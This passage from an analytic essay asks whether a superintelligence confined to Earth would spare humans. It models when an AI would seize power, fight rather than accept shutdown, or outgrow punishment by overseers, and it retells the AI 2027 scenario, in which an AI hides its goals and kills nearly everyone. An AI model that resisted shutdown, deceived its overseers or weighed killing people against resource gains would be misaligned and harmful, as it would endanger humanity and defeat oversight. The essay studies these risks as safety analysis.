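A superintelligence could therefore feed people on much less land, for example by growing crops indoors under lamps. Suppose solar panels turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, lamps turn half the electricity into light, and crops turn 2% of the light into food. Feeding everyone would then take 1.7 million square kilometres of panels, about the area of Alaska. Microbes can also make food from hydrogen produced with electricity. If they turned a fifth of the electricity into food, 86,000 square kilometres of panels would be enough, about the area of Austria.

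| How people get their food | Share of Earth needed for eight billion people | People that one millionth of Earth could feed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's farmland, including pasture | 9% | 85,000 |
| Today's cropland alone | 3% | 250,000 |
| Crops under lamps | 0.3% | 2.4 million |
| Microbes fed with electricity | 0.02% | 47 million |
| Perfect conversion of sunlight into food | 0.0005% | 1.7 billion |

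A w of one millionth is too small to save everyone by any of these methods, but one thousandth would be enough if the system made food with microbes. People would also need water, shelter and a tolerable climate. The system would have to build the food factories before it took over the farms, and an impatient system might take the farms first.

The last column matters if the system values humanity as a whole more than it values each person. It might then keep alive as many people as its millionth could support and let the rest die.

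Guarding people would also take a larger share of a confined system's resources. The ten guards per person imagined in the previous section would use about one part in 100,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. That alone is ten times what a system with a w of one millionth would give up.

The confined system would also have a smaller lead over humans. If it left people their farmland, it would have only about ten times as much sunlight as they did, instead of billions of times as much. It could still be much better at using its share, but r would probably never get as small as it could for a system with the Sun's whole output.

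### A share of its resources or a fixed price

These comparisons assume that w is the same share however much the system has. That is true if each doubling of its resources is worth the same amount to it, as with a logarithm. Giving up a share s of total resources R then costs it

ln(R) − ln((1 − s)R) = −ln(1 − s)

which is close to s when s is small. The total R cancels, so a tiny share matters little to the system and a large share matters a lot.

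Confinement would make no difference, however, to whether humans were spared by a system that always wants more paperclips and values each one equally. Suppose it would give up a quadrillion paperclips to keep humanity alive. Earth's sunlight would make the same number of paperclips whether or not the system also had the rest of the Sun's output. Confined or not, it would spare humans if that number was less than a quadrillion, but not if it was more. Because the quadrillion is fixed, the system's w would be a much larger share on Earth than in the solar system.

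This also follows from a model in Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, an AI weighs its own output against human welfare, giving human welfare a weight α between 0 and 1. If the AI doesn't need people at all, it will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

Here κ is the output the AI would get from all available resources, x is the share humans need, and b is their welfare before AI. Going from one planet to the whole solar system multiplies κ by about two billion and divides x by the same number, so κx and the minimum α stay the same.

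Confinement makes humans less safe mainly if the system would devote a fixed share of its resources to their welfare, as someone might give 1% of their income to charity. An AI trained on human writing might care about humans in this way, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

### Lovelock's case for coexistence

Lovelock thought that machines tied to Earth would have a reason to protect life. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and living things help keep the planet cool by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Machines would need a cool planet too, so Lovelock argued in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020) that they would need humans and the whole organic world "initially at least". He wrote that there would be no war because "Gaia will keep the peace", where Gaia is his name for Earth as a single system in which living things keep conditions suitable for life.

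Lovelock thought neither humans nor machines could tolerate temperatures above about 50 °C, according to Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*. That limit is too low for computers, since Musk wants AI chips in orbit to run at 97 °C, but it makes more sense for the planet. *Novacene* warns that if Earth reached 47 °C, it would soon begin to heat up irreversibly and become like Venus, according to *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*. Even machines that work well in a warmer climate would have reason to prevent that.

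A confined system would have a reason to limit the damage it did to Earth, because it couldn't move elsewhere. But this would protect people only up to a point, since warming of 12 K could make large areas unlivable for humans while leaving the machines in working order.

It is also doubtful that machines would need humans to keep Earth cool. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock says that plants must capture the Sun's energy and that the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". A superintelligence could take over that role. Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who edited *Novacene*, writes in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Gaia would carry on without us. The London Review of Books review *Our Cyborg Progeny* also questions whether humans are needed to control the climate, and suggests that the machines might keep us around out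 of nostalgia.

Lovelock's argument could even give a machine a reason to act against humans. People are warming the planet, so a machine trying to keep it cool might protect the forests and plankton but get rid of the power stations. It could do this without killing anyone, but the argument gives it no reason to prefer a method that spares people.

Machines could also replace the cooling that plants provide. Over long periods, living things help rocks absorb the carbon dioxide that volcanoes release, which is roughly 0.4 billion tonnes a year. Existing machines can capture carbon dioxide from the air using about 8 gigajoules per tonne. Capturing all the volcanic carbon dioxide would therefore take

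0.4 × 10⁹ tonnes × 8 × 10⁹ joules ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ joules a year

or about 100 gigawatts. That is less than twice what data centres used in 2025, and only an eighth of what human bodies use. Killing all plants would create additional work, because they would release a great deal of carbon dioxide as they decayed. Life also affects clouds and the reflectivity of the land. But the estimate shows that a system with even a small part of Earth's energy could probably do the job itself.

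Mirrors could offset the brightening of the Sun. Lovelock's figure of a 20% increase over 3.5 billion years averages about 0.6% per 100 million years. Floating mirrors on a little over 1% of Earth's surface could offset 100 million years of brightening at that rate, allowing for reflected light that the atmosphere absorbs on its way back out. Lovelock told Science Focus that mirrors would be well within the machines' capability. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that he expects the machines both to preserve organic life and to use geoengineering.

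Lovelock didn't expect this partnership to last. Later in his scenario, machines might replace plants with electronic light collectors and let the oxygen level fall. Powell quotes him predicting that "organic Gaia will probably die" and that the machines won't grieve for humans. Without plants, people would starve long before they suffocated, because the air holds enough oxygen for eight billion people to breathe for more than 100,000 years.

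He also did not think that machines were strictly confined to Earth. He expected them to stay because he thought nowhere else in the solar system was better, though he allowed that they might eventually find somewhere that was. That is a reasonable view of where to live, but it matters less for a machine whose main goal is to get energy.

Lovelock suggested that machines might exhibit live people, much as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. By the earlier calculation, a system that gave up one millionth of Earth could feed 85,000 people on today's kind of farm, which is more people than an exhibition would need.

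### Would it live off human work?

A system might also spare people because it could profit from what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a selfish superintelligence with no rivals might leave humans much of their output. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why autocrats tax their subjects instead of taking everything. If people keep some of what they make, they will make more next year, and the autocrat can take a share of that too.

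Suppose a ruler values each year's takings 5% less than those of the year before. Taking half of every harvest is worth

0.5 / 0.05 = 10

whole harvests to that ruler. Taking everything once is worth only one. A patient ruler therefore does much better by leaving people half.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the system nor escape to a rival, and that the system cares little about the future. Even then, he thinks people might protect themselves by threatening to produce only enough to survive, so that the system would have to compensate them in advance for anything more.

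The argument works if the system can't get the same output without people. A medieval lord needed peasants to farm his land, but a superintelligence with capable robots could remove the people and use the land itself. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, including pasture. Covered with solar panels, that area would supply about 280 kilowatts on average, enough to power 23 human brains' worth of computing on AI chips from about 2023, or 14,000 on hardware as efficient as the brain. Few people could do enough work for the system to make up for the computing it would lose by leaving them that land.

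A patient system would be even more willing to make the change, because it would benefit from the panels for longer. Thompson's conclusion is therefore more plausible for a system that still lacks robots and factories than for one that has all the machinery it wants.

Mohseni similarly concludes from a model that an AI with no concern for humans will leave them as well off as before only while it depends on them or they can do it enough damage. Competition between AIs for human partners doesn't change this, because no AI will give people more for their help than the help is worth to it. He compares this to *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism. Its ancestors lost their mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondria had performed.

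### Conditions that suit machines

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that the danger doesn't depend on whether a superintelligence wants to harm anyone. Chipmaking requires extremely high temperatures and toxic chemicals, while finished chips often work best in the cold. Water and oxygen corrode metal, but humans need both, along with a narrow range of temperatures.

Landry and Ellen argue that no control system can track and correct every effect that a large population of machines has on its surroundings. Some of those effects will happen to help the machines survive or make more machines. The parts that produce such effects will become more common, even if nobody planned it. Over time, the environment will suit machines better and humans worse. On this account, giving the first system good intentions wouldn't help for long, because selection would eventually work against those intentions.

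One critic replied that the machines wouldn't need to stay on Earth, because they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but others would do better staying where the factories and power supplies already were. Those that stayed could make Earth unlivable within a few decades.

If machines can't leave Earth, the critic's reply fails. Mohseni accepts a similar reply to his own argument, that an AI may leave humans as well off as before if it can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. A confined AI with an unbounded goal could not get everything it wants that way, because it would want any land or energy that people used.

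Landry and Ellen need to show more than that machines and people prefer different conditions. Factories already create the conditions they need inside sealed rooms, while their workers breathe ordinary air outside. Corrosion costs present economies about 3% of their output, so a machine economy would gain from a world without oxygen or water. But the gain would be limited, and coatings or better alloys could provide some of it without changing the atmosphere.

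The critic also pointed out that people sometimes resist dangerous incentives for generations, and that a superintelligence might be much better at this. Landry and Ellen answer that evolution shaped humans to live with one another, whereas machines wouldn't suffer from harming the environment that humans need. Their answer gives a reason to worry about what selection would favour, but it doesn't prove that controlling machines is impossible, because a single system could keep checking its copies and correct any that had changed.

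Mohseni's model gives a way to estimate how strongly selection would favour machines that left people nothing. Suppose each type of AI grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. One type leaves humans a share x, and the other leaves them nothing. The selfish type spreads unless the others punish it enough. If overseers detect it with probability q₀ and take away a fraction f of its resources, the expected punishment has to satisfy

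f × q₀ > x

For AIs in a complete swarm, x could be as low as 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so almost any punishment would be enough. On Earth, if people kept today's farmland, x would be about 9%.

The difference also affects how fast the selfish type would spread without punishment. If the generous type kept 91% of what it could have and the selfish type kept everything, the selfish type could grow from one in a million to half the population in about 140 rounds of growth. In the swarm, the same change would take about 30 billion rounds.

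Overseers might become unreliable as the selfish type spread, because some of them would be selfish too. Suppose the overseers initially catch half of the selfish AIs and take a fifth of the resources of each one they catch. The expected punishment is then 10%, slightly more than the 9.4% the selfish AIs gain on Earth. Once about 6% of the overseers were selfish, the expected punishment would no longer exceed the gain, and the selfish type would take over. In the swarm, the same rules would keep working until nearly every overseer was selfish.

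These calculations assume many AIs and today's farming methods. Feeding people with microbes would reduce x on Earth to about 0.02%, so modest punishments would be enough again. But caring about humans would still be a much greater competitive disadvantage for AIs confined to Earth than for AIs in space.

### Does a bigger prize make takeover more tempting?

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists three requirements for a rational AI to try to take over: the ability to plan, a suitable kind of goal, and incentives that favour the attempt. Confinement mainly affects the incentives.

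Suppose a system with an unbounded goal values every unit of energy equally. It has a probability p of winning everything if it tries to take over, and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it can have a share q peacefully. With R as the total available resources, it tries to take over if

p × R > q × R

or simply if p > q. The size of the prize cancels out. A system with a 50% chance of success would accept half of Earth peacefully if it could never leave, but it would demand half of the solar system if it could.

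Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes the same calculation for the universe. If an AI had a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep it from trying. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that even a generous offer might not work, because the AI might not believe that people would keep their promise. If they did keep it, the AI could use its new resources to seize the rest.

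Access to space could still make a peaceful agreement easier by raising q. People have little use for most of the Sun's output. If they kept all the sunlight that reaches Earth and let the system have the rest, q would be greater than 99.9999999%. The system would then gain from a war only if its chance of losing was below about one in two billion, even if the war used up and destroyed nothing.

A system that couldn't leave Earth would get nothing if people kept the whole planet, 50% of the sunlight if people shared it equally with the system, and 91% if people kept only their farmland. A system with a 99% chance of winning would reject all three arrangements but accept the one that gave it the rest of the solar system.

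A superintelligence might be almost certain of winning. Forethought acknowledges that its proposals for paying AIs to cooperate wouldn't work on such a system, and an agreement about space might not last either. Once the system had a complete swarm, it would be so powerful that p, its chance of winning, would be close to one. People on Earth would then depend on its concern for them, or on its reluctance to break agreements.

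A larger prize can also make a war more attractive if the cost of fighting is fixed. If a takeover costs C units of energy, the condition becomes

(p − q) × R > C

When p is only slightly larger than q, the gain from taking over one planet might not cover C, but the gain from taking over a solar system could. If p is no larger than q, no prize is big enough to justify the attempt.

A war on Earth might also disrupt the confined system's only source of energy, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight from its solar panels for years. That would matter a great deal to an impatient system, but not much to one that expected to use the planet for millions of years.

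### Submit, fight or leave

A system might want to take over even if it had a large peaceful share, because people could switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a system that earns one unit of reward in each period. It values each period's reward by a factor γ relative to the previous one, and people have a probability h of switching it off in each period. If it submits to human control, its expected reward is

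1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

If it fights, it pays a cost C and can never be switched off again, so it gets

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and h = 1%, submitting is worth about 50 units and fighting is worth 99 − C, where C is what the system loses by fighting. The system therefore fights if C is less than about 49 units. Fighting always succeeds in this model, which makes it more attractive than it would be in reality.

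Saklakov doesn't consider escape to space. If getting beyond human reach reduced the system's payoff by 10 units and defeating humanity reduced it by 30, leaving would be worth 89 units, fighting 69 and submitting 50. The system would then leave if it could, and fight if it were confined.

Access to space could therefore prevent some wars that neither side needed to fight. But this would work only if the system thought it would be safe after leaving. If it expected people to follow it or build a rival on Earth, leaving would only reduce the danger to itself, and it might fight anyway. People who feared that it would return might also try to stop it from leaving.

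Saklakov also argues that if people know the system loses nothing by fighting, they have a reason to switch it off first, which gives the system a reason to act before they do. He concludes that peace is stable only if the system would be worse off fighting than cooperating. A system that cared enough about people would meet that condition whether or not it could leave Earth.

### Goals that Earth could not satisfy

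Confinement matters most for goals that Earth's resources can't meet but the solar system's easily could. It hardly matters for a goal as small as counting the sand on one island.

A superintelligence might want ten times as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth. If it could collect energy in space, it would need less than five billionths of the Sun's output and could leave Earth alone. If it were confined to Earth, it couldn't reach its goal even by taking the entire planet. If it valued partial progress, it would want all the land it could get, including every farm. If only complete success counted, it would have no reason to take anything for that goal.

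For many goals, extra resources would become gradually less useful instead of suddenly useless. Suppose a system's satisfaction is

x / (x + 1)

where x is its energy, measured in multiples of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. It can always become more satisfied, but never by more than a fixed total amount.

Suppose people offer such a system one millionth of the energy within its reach. If it can use the Sun's whole output, a millionth is 2,200 times Earth's sunlight, which brings its satisfaction to 99.95% of the maximum. It would risk losing that only if its chance of winning everything was greater than 99.95%. If it were confined to Earth, the same share would give it almost no satisfaction, while taking the planet would bring it to 50%, so it would gain by trying to take over if its chance of success was more than about two in a million.

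A confined system with this goal wouldn't necessarily fight, but people would have to offer it much more. If they offered half of Earth's sunlight, it would cooperate unless its chance of winning was greater than two-thirds. Giving up half the planet would protect people less than offering one millionth of the Sun's output to a system that could leave.

Forethought recommends training AIs to value extra resources less as they get more. An AI trained this way might prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. But it matters how quickly the extra value declines. If a system's satisfaction rises with the square root of its resources, it tries to take over when

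p × √R > √(qR)

or when p² > q. The size of the prize cancels out again. With a 50% chance of winning, the system would accept a quarter of everything instead of half, but it would want a quarter whether it had one planet or a whole solar system. Access to space makes such a system easier to satisfy only if it raises the share that people are willing to give up.

In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether this training would work reliably on a superintelligence, especially in situations very different from those it was trained on. The author thought the training was more likely to work on weaker AIs, which might then help people make later AIs safer.

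Even a system whose goal could easily be met on Earth might try to avoid being switched off. If it could leave, it might move its machinery somewhere hard for people to reach, such as an asteroid. A confined system would always share a planet with humans, who had already built one superintelligence and might build another.

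## Would it be dangerous before it was able to leave?

Even a superintelligence that could eventually leave Earth would in practice be confined there at first, because it would depend on people to make its chips and run its power stations.

Until it could leave Earth, a superintelligence would compete with people for land and energy, and people might still be able to switch it off. It would also have more to lose from being switched off than a system that could never leave, because it would miss the chance to use the Sun's whole output.

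People would have some protection while the system needed their work, but that protection would probably end before the system could leave. Machines that could build and repair themselves in space without help could also run mines and factories on Earth. For a time, the system would still depend on Earth without needing people. The danger would depend partly on how long this period lasted.

### Robots that build robots

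In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He assumes AI that can do human jobs at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence and no other new technology. If a $30,000 robot replaced a worker paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of nonstop work.

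His method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In a toy economy with only robots and metal, making one robot might wear out 0.3 robots and use 0.4 tonnes of metal, while making one tonne of metal might wear out 0.2 robots and use 0.1 tonnes. Making one robot and one tonne of metal would then use up 0.5 robots and 0.5 tonnes of metal. An economy with 1,000 robots and 1,000 tonnes of metal could turn them into 2,000 of each, then 4,000, and so on.

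Binder does this for 402 American industries, using 2017 government data, and finds that output could double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. Real economies grow much more slowly because extra factories are useless without workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots supplied the labour and people consumed only half, output would double every 20 months.

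The start would be slower, because few suitable robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He doesn't expect minerals to run out soon, and mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil would run short, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

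Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also discusses thermodynamic limits on growth. The energy it takes to make a solar panel gives a simple example. If a panel takes a time τ to generate that much energy, and all the energy goes into making more panels, their number doubles every

τ × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 τ

Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy needed to make them, so their number could double about every eight months at best. Sunlight near Mercury is about 49 times as strong as average sunlight on the ground, so the same panels could double there in about five days if they could withstand the heat and energy were the only limit on production. Once a system had working factories near the Sun, they could grow much faster than its factories on Earth.

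### While it still needs people

Human workers might become more valuable at first. Binder thinks the robot boom could draw more people into factories, because demand for machinery would rise before there were enough robots to make it. After machines could do most jobs, a few tasks might still require people.

Growth could continue for years before a few such tasks limited it. If people must still do a share h of the work, those who have lost their other jobs can move into it, so production can grow by a factor of 1/h before workers run short. At one doubling a year, that takes log₂(1/h) years. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder's example, the shortage would come after a little over four years, and with one task in 1,000, after about ten. He expects the last tasks to be automated by then.

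This dependence protects people more if losing them could destroy the system than if it would only delay it. If losing human workers would set it back by three years, a patient system planning to settle the universe would lose only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what it could eventually reach, which would give it little reason to keep people alive. But if there were a 1% chance that its power stations would fail for good before it learned to repair them, killing people would reduce what it could expect to reach by 1%. People are therefore safest while the system can't survive without them, and that period may end long before they stop being useful to it.

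The system might also need only some people. A chip industry that depended on a million engineers would depend on the farmers and doctors who kept them alive, but not on all eight billion people.

A system that planned to get rid of people would still have a reason to treat them well while it needed them, so its good behaviour then would be weak evidence of how it would treat them later. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, mentions keeping human allies for a transitional period as a reason an AI might kill fewer people.

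Binder worries that governments would also stop needing people. Rulers have depended on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. A government with automated factories and weapons could ignore its people, as some governments funded by oil already do. People might therefore lose much of their power even if no superintelligence turned against them.

### Would it use Earth up first?

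Asteroids hold far more metal than any mine on Earth, but people still dig in Australia because the ore there is cheaper to reach. A superintelligence would find both space travel and mining on Earth easier than people do. It could still start with the nearest materials, factories and power lines and turn to space only when those became scarce, by which time there might not be enough left for people to live on.

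Launching solar panels takes little energy compared with what they could collect in space. A square metre of panel weighing four kilograms would generate about 290 watts more in space than on average ground, assuming 25% efficiency. Even if launching it took as much propellant per kilogram as Falcon Heavy needs, the panel would make up for that energy in about four months. Earth's real advantage over space is its existing industry.

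That advantage could last a long time. Matching humanity's present energy use would take 200 million tonnes of equipment in space, at the 100 kilowatts per tonne that Musk claims for satellites. A 100-tonne seed factory would have to double 21 times to reach that mass.

Meanwhile, industry on Earth would be growing. If energy use doubled in four years, then in two, then every year, it would reach 60 times the present level in about ten years. If the energy came from fusion, that would use up the 1% heat budget. After four more years of growth, industry would release heat 16 times as fast, which might be enough to make the oceans boil eventually. If the energy came from fossil fuels, the damage would come sooner, because one year's carbon dioxide emissions at 60 times the present energy use would exceed all that people have ever released from fuel.

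If the seed factory launched on the first day of this boom and doubled every year, it would have about 10 gigawatts of power after ten years, while industry on Earth would have more than 100,000 times as much. So a system could start expanding into space immediately and still make Earth unlivable before most of its industry was off the planet.

That outcome isn't inevitable, because the system could send more than one seed. If it launched a million tonnes of self-copying machinery at the start, the machinery would need only eight doublings to match humanity's present energy use. Factories near the Sun might also double much faster than once a year.

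Expanding into space also wouldn't require using all of Earth first. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) treats the resources needed to settle thousands of superclusters of galaxies as just those needed to launch the first spacecraft, since its descendants would do the rest. After launching its first factories, a system could keep growing on part of Earth and leave the rest to people, but it could just as easily take the whole planet. Whether it spared people would depend on what it would lose by sparing them.

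### What a delay costs

If the system grew on only part of Earth, it would reach any given size later. Leaving a share s of the planet to people reduces the room for its industry to 1 − s, which sets it back by

log₂(1 / (1 − s)) doublings

Farmland now covers 9% of Earth's surface, so leaving it alone would mean 0.14 fewer doublings of industry, a delay of about 50 days if industry doubled every year. Leaving people half the planet would mean a delay of a year. Growing to 10 or 20 times the 1% heat budget might eventually boil the oceans, and staying within the budget instead would mean a delay of three or four years, unless the system could move its growth into space.

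Bostrom (2003) made an early estimate of how many potential lives are lost through delays like these. He counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that a civilisation could use each star's energy to simulate human minds. On these figures, about 10²⁹ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the supercluster. Even if only ordinary biological humans are counted, the loss is more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

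These losses are enormous, but they are a tiny share of the total. Cosmic expansion puts about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe out of reach each year, as calculated earlier. Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies range from about 4 billion to 20 billion, so a year's delay would lose between one and four of them. An AI interested only in the solar system would lose a similar share. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of wasted sunlight is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what remains.

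Using up Earth quickly would therefore gain a patient system very little. Even a four-year head start would be worth 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. It would lose more by protecting the whole environment than by keeping people in shelters, but he thinks the loss would probably still be less than a billionth.

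Bostrom argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a patient superintelligence thinking about its own survival should accept a year's delay if that cut its chance of failure by even one in five billion.

Patience could make the system either safer or more dangerous for people. It would have little reason to hurry, so it could leave them their land. But if they had even a one in a million chance of stopping it, it would gain more by removing that threat than it would lose from a 5,000-year delay. The chance might be much higher before it left Earth, when it still depended on power stations that people could reach.

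An impatient system would have the opposite priorities. It might wreck the environment to gain a month but care less about threats in the distant future. Greenblatt says impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because time spent fighting for control reduces the value of winning more for an impatient AI, and because such an AI is more willing to accept a deal now. Like Christiano, he sees more danger if several AIs are racing each other. He also thinks an AI could care slightly about people but never get around to protecting them, as human organisations often neglect very small priorities.

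Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, industrial growth would have about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone. Including deaths from the takeover itself, he expects about half of the people alive to die. These numbers are personal judgements from notes he describes as low-effort.

Greenblatt's estimate includes many deaths that the AI doesn't intend. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin considers this unlikely because people would fight back if machines were destroying the places they lived. He therefore expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. This objection is good if the growth takes years and people can see what is happening, but weaker if they have already handed over their armies and governments, or if the damage comes from heat and pollution that they notice too late.

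### How AI 2027 describes the build-up

AI 2027 (2025) is a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive and what it might do. In one of its two endings, an American AI secretly acquires its own goals and gains the government's trust. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AIs plan new factories. Many people come to build the factories for very high wages, and the AI directs these workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories are making a million robots a month.

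In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with a joint successor, which people wrongly believe is on their side. Most human work has become pointless by then, but people have generous incomes and cures for most diseases. The robot economy fills its zones and parts of the ocean in early 2030, then spends about three months building around people. In mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. It stores scans of human brains. Its machines then spread through the solar system, and by 2035 they have launched trillions of tonnes of material into space.

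This scenario isn't evidence that events would happen in this order. The AI 2027 team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and the team says it isn't particularly attached to this version. In the scenario's other ending, people slow down and stay in control.

The story is still useful because it makes the assumptions, including one about speed, easier to check. If output doubled every year, a million robots a month at the end of 2028 would become fewer than three million by the middle of 2030. People already make more than twice that many cars and trucks each month without running out of land, so robots could fill the planet by 2030 only if growth became far faster. AI 2027 presents this as possible because some plants and insects double in weeks. It even describes a hypothetical organism, something like indigestible algae, that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in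 two months. Nobody has shown that factories could copy themselves anywhere near that fast.

The AI's motive for killing people is also somewhat unclear. They are in its way, but a patient AI would lose almost nothing by working around them for a few more years. The AI in the story is very patient, waiting unusually long to be sure of winning. Killing people makes sense if it doesn't care about them at all or still sees them as a threat, but less sense if it cares about them even slightly.

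The most plausible part of AI 2027 may be that the AI's need for people does little to protect them. The AI still depends on human builders in 2028, but the scenario treats the end of 2027 as probably people's last chance to regain control. The builders could stop the factories only if they knew what the AI was planning and acted together. They don't know, and each is paid well to keep working.

### Would developing space sooner help?

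Smith wants to develop space sooner so that people and AIs compete less. In the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, he points out that space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people.

The proposal could help most by shortening the time when a superintelligence no longer needed people but still needed Earth. If people had already built a million tonnes of self-copying industry in space, the superintelligence could skip about 13 of the doublings it would need if it started from a 100-tonne seed. At one doubling a year, this could move its growth off Earth about 13 years sooner. It might then have somewhere better to expand before its industry on Earth became dangerous.

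Ordinary data centres in orbit would help much less, because they can't make more of themselves. SpaceX's planned million satellites would use only about 1% as much energy as humanity does now. They might ease demand for land and grid power, but they wouldn't let a superintelligence grow without Earth.

In The Conversation, Garrett argues that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to settle other planets, and that competing military AIs could destroy both humanity and themselves. He estimates that a technological civilisation might typically last less than 100 years, based on the time between when humans could first signal other stars, around 1960, and when superintelligence might arrive, around 2040. He recommends strict regulation of AI and much more effort to settle other worlds.

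He bases the start and end dates in his estimate on our civilisation alone, and assumes that superintelligence will end it. The estimate illustrates his worry better than it measures how long civilisations last.

A second world would be good protection against a disaster that stayed on Earth. If two self-sufficient worlds each had a 10% chance of being destroyed and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1%. A superintelligence could closely link the two risks. If Earth's 10% risk came from a superintelligence, and one that destroyed humanity on Earth had a 90% chance of reaching the second world and doing the same there, the chance of losing both that way would be 9%.

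A Mars colony would protect people from a war in which the AIs also destroyed themselves, the case that worries Garrett most, but it would offer little protection from a system that survived and expanded. The colonists would also need machines for air, water and heat, and they would have to make for themselves everything they had been importing. That would be very difficult by 2040.

### Who would own the rest of the solar system?

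Developing space early could also give a superintelligence a base that people couldn't reach. If it had computers only on Earth, it would lose everything when people cut off its power, but with a working factory near Mercury, it could lose all its computers on Earth and still rebuild. It might then see people as less of a threat, but they would also have little to bargain with.

It could also settle who owned nearly all the resources in the solar system before people had agreed how to share them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but American law has allowed companies to own what they mine there since 2015. Neither was designed for factories that could use up a planet, and a treaty would have little effect if nobody on Earth could enforce it against the owner.

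The first owner would have a growing advantage. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The leader could use its extra factories to occupy the best sites near the Sun or to stop later arrivals. If its goals were bad or merely mistaken, people might never get a chance to correct them.

By the earlier calculation, if all of humanity spent 1,000 years deciding how to share space, it would lose less than one part in five million of the reachable universe. But a company or country that waited alone might lose its share to one that didn't. Binder expects the same problem with robot economies on Earth, because the profits would be so large that some country would eventually allow them. An agreement to wait would therefore have to cover everyone who could launch a seed factory, including any superintelligence.

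People could also allow industry in space but keep it dependent on advanced chips from Earth, and cut off the supply if something went wrong. But the system would still have a reason to seize the chip factories on Earth, and it would be trying to learn how to replace them. If it managed to replace them, it would need less from Earth, and people could no longer stop it by withholding chips.
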